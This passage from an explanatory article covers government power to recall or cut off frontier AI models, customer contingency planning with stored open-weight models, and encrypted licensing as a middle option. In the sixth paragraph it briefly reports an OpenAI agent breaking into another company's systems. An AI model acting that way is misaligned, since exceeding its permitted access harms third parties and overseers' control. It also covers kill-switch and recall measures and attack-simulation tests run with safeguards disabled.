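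The June order alarmed customers abroad because it succeeded in cutting off their access. Companies in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and usually had no claim for compensation. Spreading their work across Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not have helped, because all three got the model from Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defence against hackers, and that the United States has now shown it can end that access overnight. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off.

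Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep a third model whose weights they store themselves. They insist on stored weights because a government can close a download site or a cloud service as easily as it can close a developer's interface. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to the stored model. They estimate that building enough computing capacity for sensitive government work would cost a country without a frontier developer tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than trying to keep up with frontier training.

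Most buyers would store an open-weight model, because the owners of the best closed models rarely sell copies. The open-weight model would be less capable. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, with leading closed models on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the difference would be smaller for an ordinary user. A defender who wants the better model as a fallback has to ask its developer for a licensed copy.

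The United States wants similar protection. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of important systems. The Department of War already had that control over its copies of Claude, so Anthropic could not have cut off its access during their dispute.

Having a copy of a model's weights only partly protects a customer from losing access. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, and a customer that rents those chips from an American cloud firm now depends on that firm for hardware instead of on a supplier for the model. The copy also gets no improvements after a cut-off. Customers that can adapt weights only inside the seller's own cloud, as with Microsoft's MAI models, have no protection against the seller.

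### What easy recall costs

The features that let a developer recall a dangerous model also let it, or its government, cut off a user for a bad reason. Anthropic could have used a remote switch in the Department of War's systems to stop a massacre or an illegal surveillance programme, but also to win a contract dispute during a war, a risk no government would accept from a supplier. The government could likewise misuse its power over Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted that the June order came from an administration already fighting Anthropic in court, and that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

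Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not cooperate before release, S&P Global reported. OpenAI had already given a small group of partners first access to its next models at the government's request. In July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The case for such a power is strong when a model is causing serious harm, because a court case could take months. In June, however, the government used its power in response to a flaw whose seriousness was disputed, under rules that set no clear standard for when a model is too dangerous.

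A recall power also becomes less useful if governments use it carelessly. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe, although allied with Washington, spent heavily on its own system, Galileo. Buyers who fear losing Claude may turn to downloaded models that nobody can recall, including models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Partly for this reason, Anthropic, Woodward and Rogoyski all want published criteria and a fair process for restrictions.

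A developer could choose a middle option between a remote switch and an unrestricted copy by licensing an encrypted copy that stops working unless the developer renews its key every 90 days. A customer in a dispute would have up to three months to find a replacement, and the developer could still end the model's use, provided the hardware kept the customer from extracting the weights. Three months would be too long if the model were helping someone attack power stations. For the most dangerous models, there is a stronger case for keeping recall fast and legally limiting who may order it. Developers could more safely sell permanent copies of older models, whose abilities are already available elsewhere, so a customer that lost access to a frontier model would still have a model to run.
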